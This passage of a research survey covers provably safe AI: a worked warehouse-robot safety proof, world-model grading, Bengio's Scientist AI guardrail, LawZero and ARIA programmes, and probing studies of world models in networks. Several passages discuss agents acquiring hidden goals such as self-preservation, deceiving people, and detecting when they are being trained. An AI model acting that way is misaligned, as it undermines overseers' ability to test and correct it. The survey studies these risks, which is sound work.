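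Engineers could instead try to make the agent's policy readable and prove its safety directly. Dalrymple's group accepts that this may work, but expects a readable world model to be easier to build in many domains. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

### A proof for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot example, in which all the figures are invented, shows what such a guarantee involves. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person.

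The robot drives at 1 metre per second. Once it detects someone, it takes 0.2 seconds to react and another half second to brake, and it travels 0.45 metres in that time. The world model assumes that people move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, so a person can cover at most 1.4 metres in the same 0.7 seconds. Together they can close a gap of

0.45 + 1.4 = 1.85 metres

If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it will stop before they touch. The proof holds for every path a person could take at that speed, so it does not require a forecast of where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

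Some risk remains because the sensors may miss someone behind a rack, or the brakes may fail. Suppose that one or the other happens in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. A person steps out on 1 crossing in 100, so the risk of a collision per crossing is at most

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

Each crossing carries a risk of at most 0.00001, so the risk over 1,000 crossings, or two days' work, is at most 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, even if the crossings are not independent.

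Now suppose that 1 in 100 of the people who step out is running at 4 metres per second. A runner covers 2.8 metres while the robot is stopping, so the 2-metre rule no longer guarantees anything. The model may therefore be wrong by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per crossing, and the bound becomes

1,000 × (0.00001 + 0.0001) = 0.11

Every step of the original proof is still valid. One false assumption about people has made its conclusion 11 times too optimistic.

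Dalrymple's group gives a similar formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 crossings, this lower bound is about 0.905.

The engineers could assume a top speed of 4 metres per second instead. The robot would then have to brake for anyone within 3.25 metres, so it would stop more often for people who were never in danger. A safety inspector can challenge the figure of 2 metres per second because it is written down. If the engineers had relied on tests alone, the same assumption would have been hidden in their choice of test crossings.

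Small risks also add up over time. The robot makes 182,500 crossings a year, so a limit of 0.00001 per crossing adds up to a yearly limit of 1.8, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the risk for the year below 1%, the engineers would need a limit of about 0.00000005 per crossing, including the risk from any error in the model.

It is hard to show that a model is this accurate. If the engineers watch 30,000 crossings over 60 days and the model never fails, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.0001 per crossing. Showing that the rate is at most 0.00001 would take 600 days, and by then they could have established the same limit on the collision rate without a proof, by counting collisions. A proof therefore saves effort only if its assumptions are easier to check than the outcome itself. Some assumptions are easier to check, because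 engineers can test brakes thousands of times on a bench and reuse a good model of the aisle for the next robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to monitor the model during use. If a sensor measured someone moving at 3 metres per second, a backup controller could slow the robot to a very low speed until an engineer had revised the model. The controller might act too late to protect that person, but it would protect the next person who ran near the robot.

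### Grades of world model, specification and proof

The paper ranks world models by the safety they would provide if they worked as intended. The warehouse examples are this report's own.

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A policy trained on past crossings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next few seconds |
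| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by experts | A network that proposes equations for braking and walking |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | The stopping-distance model above, after an audit |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Braking derived from the physics of wheels and floor |
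| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A controller that never commands more than 1 metre per second |

On this scale, a JEPA like V-JEPA 2-AC would reach only Level 1, because its forecasts are latent numbers that nobody can audit directly. So a model can be good for planning but a poor basis for proof. Programs written by a language model, as in WorldCoder, could reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Engineers can also mix levels, for example by using a strict model of the brakes and a looser one of the people.

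The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | Assurance |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: improvised at Level 1, standardised at Level 2, randomly varied at Level 3 |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's responses at Level 4 and also its internal states at Level 5 |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever; at Level 7 it starts where failures seem likeliest |
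| 8 | The same, with a figure for how much remains unchecked after a limited time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple's group considers Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The warehouse argument would qualify for Level 10 because anyone can check the arithmetic, but the runner still invalidates it. A Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator would establish only what happens in the simulator.

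Specifications also have a scale, from none at Level 0 to a complete account of everything people might want at Level 7. At Level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. The warehouse rule is at Level 3, where people write formal specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to define.

### Scientist AI

In 2024, Bengio outlined an approach that Dalrymple's group placed at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passed further checks. He has since developed it into a research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. Bengio and his colleagues worry that agents trained to imitate people or to earn reward will acquire goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to achieve them.

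Their system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Both handle uncertainty explicitly. The inference machine weights each theory by its posterior probability, which is how likely the theory is given the data, instead of choosing the single best one.

Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a tall trolley. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, is that someone has parked it there, and in that case driving on is harmless. The other, with a probability of 0.3, is that a person is pushing it from behind, and then driving on has a 20% chance of causing a collision. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report no risk. Averaging over both gives

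0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

A Scientist AI could use such estimates as a guardrail for an agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is tolerable. This check is outside the agent, unlike the fixed cost functions in LeCun's design.

The guardrail's own predictions have to be honest. The 2025 paper proposes a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. A forecast of an election could change how people vote, and a system with hidden goals might exploit that, so the system could also make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

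Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of this plan into a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. Its training data separates facts from claims. If a supervisor reports that the aisle was clear, the data records only that the supervisor wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the aisle was clear. It can then learn that supervisors sometimes leave things out, without learning to do the same.

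Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Such a Predictor would be an explicit world model expressed in statements, not images, so the case for it does not depend on LeCun's claim that a general agent must learn from sensory data.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does not. If the robot has a 6% risk of a collision when it drives on and a 0.1% risk when it stops, driving on multiplies the odds of harm by about 64. If the limit were 3, the guardrail would block the action.

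According to the central theorem, training is very unlikely, under certain assumptions, to produce a Predictor that is dangerous with this guardrail in place, because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many answers. If a disaster required 20 independent underestimates, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. Because training does not take consequences into account, it does not directly favour the rare Predictors that make all 20.

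But the underestimates may not be independent, since one flaw in the network could cause all of them. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the data about equally well. The paper gives reasons to expect this but no measurements from a trained system. It also gives requirements for an algorithm that separates facts from claims, but not the algorithm itself.

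Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. They define safety relative to the posterior probabilities, which may be wrong. If the training data contained no runners, an honest Predictor could underestimate the risk from them, as the warehouse proof did. The theorem is about hidden goals, but a guardrail also has to account for the relevant dangers.

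### What LawZero and ARIA have delivered

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build Scientist AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed about C$300 million to LawZero to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million.

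LawZero's published work is still mostly theory. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument in July, proposed experiments to test the assumptions but did not report results from them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said that computing donated by NVIDIA would help it train and evaluate core components of the system. One experiment listed on its research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed a model's internal activations on one sentence, the model could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. That would weaken the evidence from tests of its behaviour, but the experiment does not show that a Scientist AI would work.

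The Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the same ideas as guaranteed safe AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, and David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to run frontier AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

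ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning because frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work into a toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs.

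Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, has made cybersecurity the first application. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will finish. Researchers on one of these projects have interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. The programme ends in late 2027.

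ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to difficulty in modeling the physical world. Still, formal proof has its best record in software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme that tested verified components, including the core of an operating system, on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. No comparable result exists yet for a general-purpose robot operating among people.

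### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the best-known case against this approach, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson doubts that engineers could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI system in the real world. Biology may be the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

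Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other method of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. The system's accurate model might be implicit, in a form that nobody can extract or audit. Many accidents also happen because a machine predicts badly. The warehouse robot could run into a person because its model of people is inaccurate.

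A better reply is that engineers can design a system and its surroundings to make proof easier. A defender of the approach, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that we only need to verify software written with verification in mind, not software in general. Another commenter also favoured programs that come with proofs, but found the more ambitious proposals wildly unrealistic.

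The same idea works for some machines. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, observes that a locomotive's safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches, because trains very rarely leave the rails. The warehouse owners could fence off the aisle and fit a gate that cuts the robot's power when the gate is opened. Engineers would then have to model the gate instead of everyone who might step out in front of the robot. But people can't be kept away from a robot in a family kitchen, or from a chatbot's advice, in this way.

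Worden's main objection is that a world model used as a guardrail must cover the human social world as well as the physical one, because an AI system's unintended effects may be social or psychological. A robot's guardrail could rely largely on geometry and the laws of motion, but a chatbot's would have to predict what a lonely or angry user will believe after reading an answer, and what that user will then do. Worden points out that theories in psychology and economics have vague limits and rarely predict individual behaviour.

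He thinks Bengio's use of probabilities partly solves the problem. A guardrail can give a wide range of possible outcomes and block an action when too many of them are bad, but it may also block many harmless actions. If the chance that an answer causes harm could be 0.1% or 10%, a guardrail with a 1% limit must either ignore the higher figure or block the answer. For the warehouse robot, the delay from a false alarm loses half a point, but people may switch off a guardrail that keeps blocking ordinary requests.

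Worden also rejects neural networks as guardrails, because nobody can build a manageable theory of how they work. He thinks the world model must be symbolic AI or conventional software, which would rule out Bengio's Predictor, at least on its own. A large random sample of tests does support an estimate for similar conditions, so Worden goes too far in saying that passing a test shows nothing about other cases. His argument is stronger for unfamiliar conditions, where a guardrail matters most.

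### Can anyone define harm, or finish the proof?

Even a perfect world model cannot make up for a bad specification. The warehouse robot would satisfy its rule if it stopped permanently in front of a fire exit. The engineers could add a rule about exits, but they would also need rules for spilled chemicals, falling crates and any other hazards they had overlooked. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that simple substitutes for it tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them.

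They reply that engineers rarely need a universal definition. Nobody can state formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian, for example, but engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit one. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what the system should aim for. These replies are convincing for machines with a narrow job, but a general assistant would need something much closer to Level 7, which nobody knows how to write.

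Proofs may also take too much work. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work showing that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that solves every case of such a problem. This does not rule out proving particular systems safe, especially systems designed for it. Chip designers already prove small parts of a design correct and test the whole with random inputs, because a full proof would be too difficult.

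AI may change this, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A language model can search for a proof by any method, and a checking program of a few hundred lines can reject invalid ones, so nobody has to trust the language model. Ammann expects that people will instead need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will still have to examine. Faster proofs would therefore help the warehouse engineers with the braking calculation, but the engineers would still have to find out how fast people run.

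Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. He argues that developers who offered only verified tools would lose out to those who offered generally capable systems. Dalrymple's group hopes that costs will fall as developers reuse specifications and methods of proof. That is plausible for a firewall or a braking system, which many companies need in much the same form, but less so for a general agent, which may need a new world model and definition of harm for each new kind of task.

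## Do language models learn how the world works?

Advocates of explicit world models and advocates of general-purpose networks disagree first about what language models already learn. A network may learn to do three things, each of which needs separate evidence: represent the current state of its environment, predict how that state will change, and use the representation or the prediction to choose what to do.

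Suppose an engineer examines the model-free warehouse robot while a tall trolley stands in the aisle. If she can read from the network's activations that someone is behind the trolley, the network represents the state. If she can also read where that person will be in two seconds should the robot keep driving, the network predicts a change. If she alters that prediction and the robot brakes, the network uses its prediction.

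Nobody can list the true state of everything a chatbot's training text describes. Researchers have therefore mostly studied small networks trained on games, routes or orbits, where an ordinary program can calculate the right answer.

### Reading a board out of Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players who place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model called Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves such as "E3, D6", without being given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began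 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probing:

1. They fed the network part of a game and recorded its activations after each layer.
2. An ordinary program worked out whether each square was empty, black or white at that moment.
3. They trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict the contents of a square from the activations.
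4. They tested the probe on positions it had not seen, and compared it with a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

At the best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the random network. A linear probe, the simplest kind, misclassified about 20%. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that a linear probe does much better when the labels describe a disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

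A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li's team also intervened. The researchers kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a board with one square changed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the gap between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was evidently working out legal moves from its internal board.

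These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents the state of the board and that this representation affects its output. They are weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of moves, because they did not test whether it could work out the board after a move the players had not made. They are no evidence of planning, because a network trained on random moves has no goal to plan towards.

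Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the puzzle is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that learned the game from reward alone. The agent's network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

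The team counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

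When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, the decoded routes became more accurate with each extra round of computation. The agent appeared to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels it began with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first was blocked.

The researchers then changed the agent's plans by editing its activations. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar strength. Making the agent push a box along the long route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with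 4% to 32% for random directions.

This evidence covers all three parts of the question, although the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of individual examples. The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers a model from behaviour alone, so it cannot show that an agent plans with that model. The evidence here shows that the Sokoban agent does plan, and it has no separate world model, so planning does not need a separate component in at least this environment.

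It is unclear how far the result extends. The agent's network has a grid of activations that lines up with the grid of the game, which makes it easier for the network to learn routes square by square. Bush's group found similar signs in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Good directions from a bad map

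A network can pass the tests used on Othello-GPT and still have a poor model of its environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping a record of the game, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

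Their main experiment used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three networks on sequences that each gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "east, north". The first network learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes recalculated after small random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks. All three gave valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

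The researchers then tested whether each network had a consistent map. Going east and then north often leads to the same corner as going north and then east. From that corner, the valid directions to a given destination are the same whichever way one arrived. A network with an accurate map would score 1 on this test. In a separate test, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another valid one and let the network continue.

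| Training routes | Current corner decoded by a probe | Consistency score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the 1% condition, there was a 1% chance of a forced detour at every turn. Popular accounts, including Quanta Magazine's, wrongly describe this as blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so roughly a third of trips would have included a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

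The network trained on random walks did much better, and size alone does not explain this. The network trained on varied street lengths also had 1.5 billion parameters and did worst, although the random-walk network had nearly three times as much training text. A more likely explanation is that random walks include many turns that drivers would not normally make, so the network was trained to continue from unusual places. Othello showed the same pattern. A network trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

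But even the random-walk network scored only 0.50 for consistency. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Occasional slips by a system with a sound map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

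### Kepler or Newton?

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network makes the same step from prediction to explanation.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planetary positions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, given a small number of correct examples. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need very few, because the force F depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them:

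F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's answers were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as 7,000 unrelated words. Nothing in the input indicated that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and the network had learned the order only roughly. Without reliable positions, it could not calculate the distances it needed to calculate the force.

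Liu's team gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not accumulate. It still did not learn Newton's law when it could look back over 100 earlier positions. Instead, the probes found the dimensions of the ellipse, almost perfectly encoded (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), while the force was encoded less precisely (R² ≈ 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, this reversed, and the fit for the force rose to 0.999. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation, because over a short interval Δt

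r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration that the sun's gravity causes.

The network that fitted ellipses made better forecasts, so nothing in training favoured the Newtonian method. The difference should matter when something disturbs the orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its next two positions already reflect the new speed, and a Newtonian calculation adjusts almost at once. An ellipse fitted to 100 earlier positions would keep describing the old orbit for some time. Liu's group speculates that mechanistic models will do better in such unfamiliar cases. A world model in the full sense must predict the effects of actions, so it has to handle such disturbances.

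### Language models as simulators

Researchers also use language models to simulate software. An earlier system, Code World Model, learned from text records of terminal commands and running programs, according to *False Prophets* (2026). The newer *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a digital environment will return after an agent acts. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web pages, Android phones and desktop operating systems. An agent can then practise on the simulator instead of the real system, which may be expensive, slow to reset or easy to damage. *False Prophets* warns that the simulator is also a new target for attackers.

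Such a simulator is an explicit world model that learns from text. If it is accurate, a system can learn the dynamics of a digital environment without sensory data. But that would be weak evidence that a system can learn how a kitchen works from text, because a terminal's inputs and outputs are already text.

The problem Vafa's group found in Manhattan can also arise here. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file changes the state of a computer but may produce no informative output. A simulator that returns a blank line is right at that step, whether or not it has kept track of the deletion. If it has not, the mistake appears only later, when the agent lists the folder and the file is still there. A simulator can therefore score well at predicting the next output while keeping a poor record of the state.

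The consistency test from Manhattan would expose this error. In one session the agent creates a temporary file and deletes it, and in another it never creates the file. The folder ends up with the same contents in both sessions, so listing it should give the same result.

Accurate predictions may also do little to improve an agent's decisions. World models for phone agents now predict the next screen as a written description, an image, or code that a browser turns into an image. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers have largely neglected how to make these predictions useful to the agent. Chu and colleagues therefore require a world model to predict the next step well and also to support long rollouts, respond correctly to interventions, follow the rules of its environment and help an agent that is using it.

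Some of the earlier failures have become much rarer in the best current models, which achieve near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those scores show that the agents could learn how small games work and use that knowledge, but not whether the knowledge was in the network's activations or in its written notes. The gap between predicting well and finding the underlying mechanism persists. Liu's group reproduced it in 2026 after correcting the flaw in the original experiment.

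### A patchwork or a partial model?

On one reading, these networks have a patchwork of local rules rather than a world model, and each rule works in situations like those in the training data. The five formulas for gravity and further work on Othello support this reading. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. The group also cites two studies from 2024 that found collections of shortcuts inside networks that had learned Othello and arithmetic.

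The other reading is that such networks have partial world models, which improve with more varied training. The random-walk network and another result from the 2025 study support this reading. The researchers trained two copies of a network to identify which colour had more discs on an Othello board. The copy that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the copy trained from scratch. Finding legal moves doesn't require counting discs, so the first copy had probably learned something more general about the board.

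Most published results fit both readings because researchers usually test one network at a time. A better experiment would train a series of networks on more and more Manhattan routes, with detours elsewhere but never in Harlem, and then force detours in Harlem. If the networks learn a patchwork, they should become more robust elsewhere but stay fragile in Harlem. If they learn a partial map, practice with detours elsewhere should help in Harlem too. The random-walk network cannot settle this because its training data included strange turns everywhere.

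Researchers could also test this by editing the network's activations. Suppose they find the activations that represent a particular bridge and change them so that the bridge is closed. A network with a map should then reroute every trip that would have crossed the bridge, while one with a patchwork would reroute only some of them, because its information about the bridge would be spread over many separate rules.

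The answer may well differ between parts of the same network. A language model could have an accurate model of a file system, which follows exact rules and appears in many training examples, but only a patchwork of heuristics for how wet plates slip. The warehouse engineer would then have to test the predictions her robot depends on, since she could infer little from good results on other subjects.

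### Small networks and frontier models

A small network's failure on a test is weak evidence about frontier models, mainly because they are trained so differently. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates. A frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks, and it can write a program that applies Newton's law and run it to check its answer. The small network's failure also depended partly on how the researchers encoded the coordinates and how much of the earlier sequence the network could use, which can both vary between designs. For the same reasons, Othello-GPT's success does not show that a chatbot keeps an accurate record of a conversation or a kitchen.

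A model that knows a law from textbooks may still fail to apply it. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force on it at 10 of them. The models had to fill in the other forces, and most of their answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 when it had to treat two equivalent sets of clues alike.

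Those models are now old, and it would be worth testing their successors the same way, but outsiders can run only some of the tests. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check whether it treats equivalent histories alike. The full orbit test requires further training on many small datasets, which Vafa's group considered infeasible for proprietary models, and probing requires access to the activations. Independent researchers can do both with open-weight models, but they need the developers' cooperation to do so with the most capable closed models.

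## Does an explicit objective make an agent safer?

Yann LeCun claims that the agent he proposes would be safe as well as capable, because it could act only by minimising an objective function its designers had chosen. He calls this "objective-driven AI". In his Harvard slides, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said language models rely on fine-tuning for safety.

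Developers score a language model's answers during training, but the model runs without that score afterwards. An objective-driven agent scores every plan it considers against its objective, so it can reject a dangerous one even if nothing similar came up in training. LeCun, quoted by the news site Crest Africa, wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails such as "don't run people over".

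In February 2026 LeCun used this idea to answer Yoshua Bengio, who had argued at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply. LeCun agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended building systems that, by construction, must fulfil the goals people give them and obey the guardrails.

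### A guardrail as a price or as a limit

In symbols, the agent looks for the actions a[0], …, a[H−1] that minimise

C_task(s[H]) + C_guard(s[1]) + … + C_guard(s[H])

where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) is the world model's prediction. C_task measures how far the final state is from the goal, and C_guard measures the danger in each state along the way. Without the guardrail terms, a warehouse robot that hit someone in the middle of the aisle and still reached the far side would have a perfect score.

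This example uses the costs from the earlier warehouse example, except that the delay from slowing down counts for only 0.2 points. The guardrail cost is 1,000 times the predicted probability of a collision. The table compares the three plans in two situations. In the first, there has been movement beside the rack and the chance that someone will step out is 15%. In the second, the aisle looks clear and the chance is 0.01%.

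| Plan | Delay | Guardrail, 15% | Total, 15% | Guardrail, 0.01% | Total, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot stops in the first case and continues in the second, which seems sensible. But this kind of guardrail is only a penalty, and a larger penalty can outweigh it. If a manager marked an order as urgent and multiplied the penalty for delay by 1,000, stopping would carry a penalty of 500 points, slowing 203 and continuing still 150, so the robot would drive on with a 15% chance of hitting someone.

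The designers could instead set a limit, such as a collision probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and exclude every plan that exceeds it. After the movement beside the rack, only stopping would meet the limit, however urgent the order. LeCun's slides describe guardrails as cost terms, while his 2026 post calls them constraints. The choice matters for safety because a sufficiently urgent order could outweigh a cost term. If someone steps out directly in front of the moving robot, every plan may exceed the limit, so the designers must also decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case.

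In either version, "by construction" means that the robot carries out the best plan it found, judged by its own predictions and cost functions. Whether that plan is safe in the real aisle depends on how good those predictions and cost functions are.

### Finding a person in the latent state

To apply the rule "don't run people over", the cost module has to detect people in a predicted state. In a JEPA, that state is a list of numbers whose meanings developed during training, and the designers assigned none of them to people. V-JEPA 2-AC avoided this difficulty because its only cost was the distance to a photograph of the goal. A photograph works much less well as a guardrail, because a cost based on a picture of one accident would penalise only scenes that resemble that accident.

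The designers would probably train a small network to recognise danger, using states that people had labelled. This can work only if the encoder has kept the relevant information. JEPA training favours leaving out whatever is hard to predict, and an arm that appears for a moment between two racks is hard to predict. If the encoder drops the arm, no guardrail that reads the latent state can respond to it.

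The meaning of the numbers can also change as the world model learns. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the discussion of his critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). Suppose the seventeenth number tracks the distance to the nearest person when the designers train the guardrail. After another month of learning, that number may track the brightness of the floor instead. An unchanged guardrail would then respond to a bright floor as if no one were nearby.

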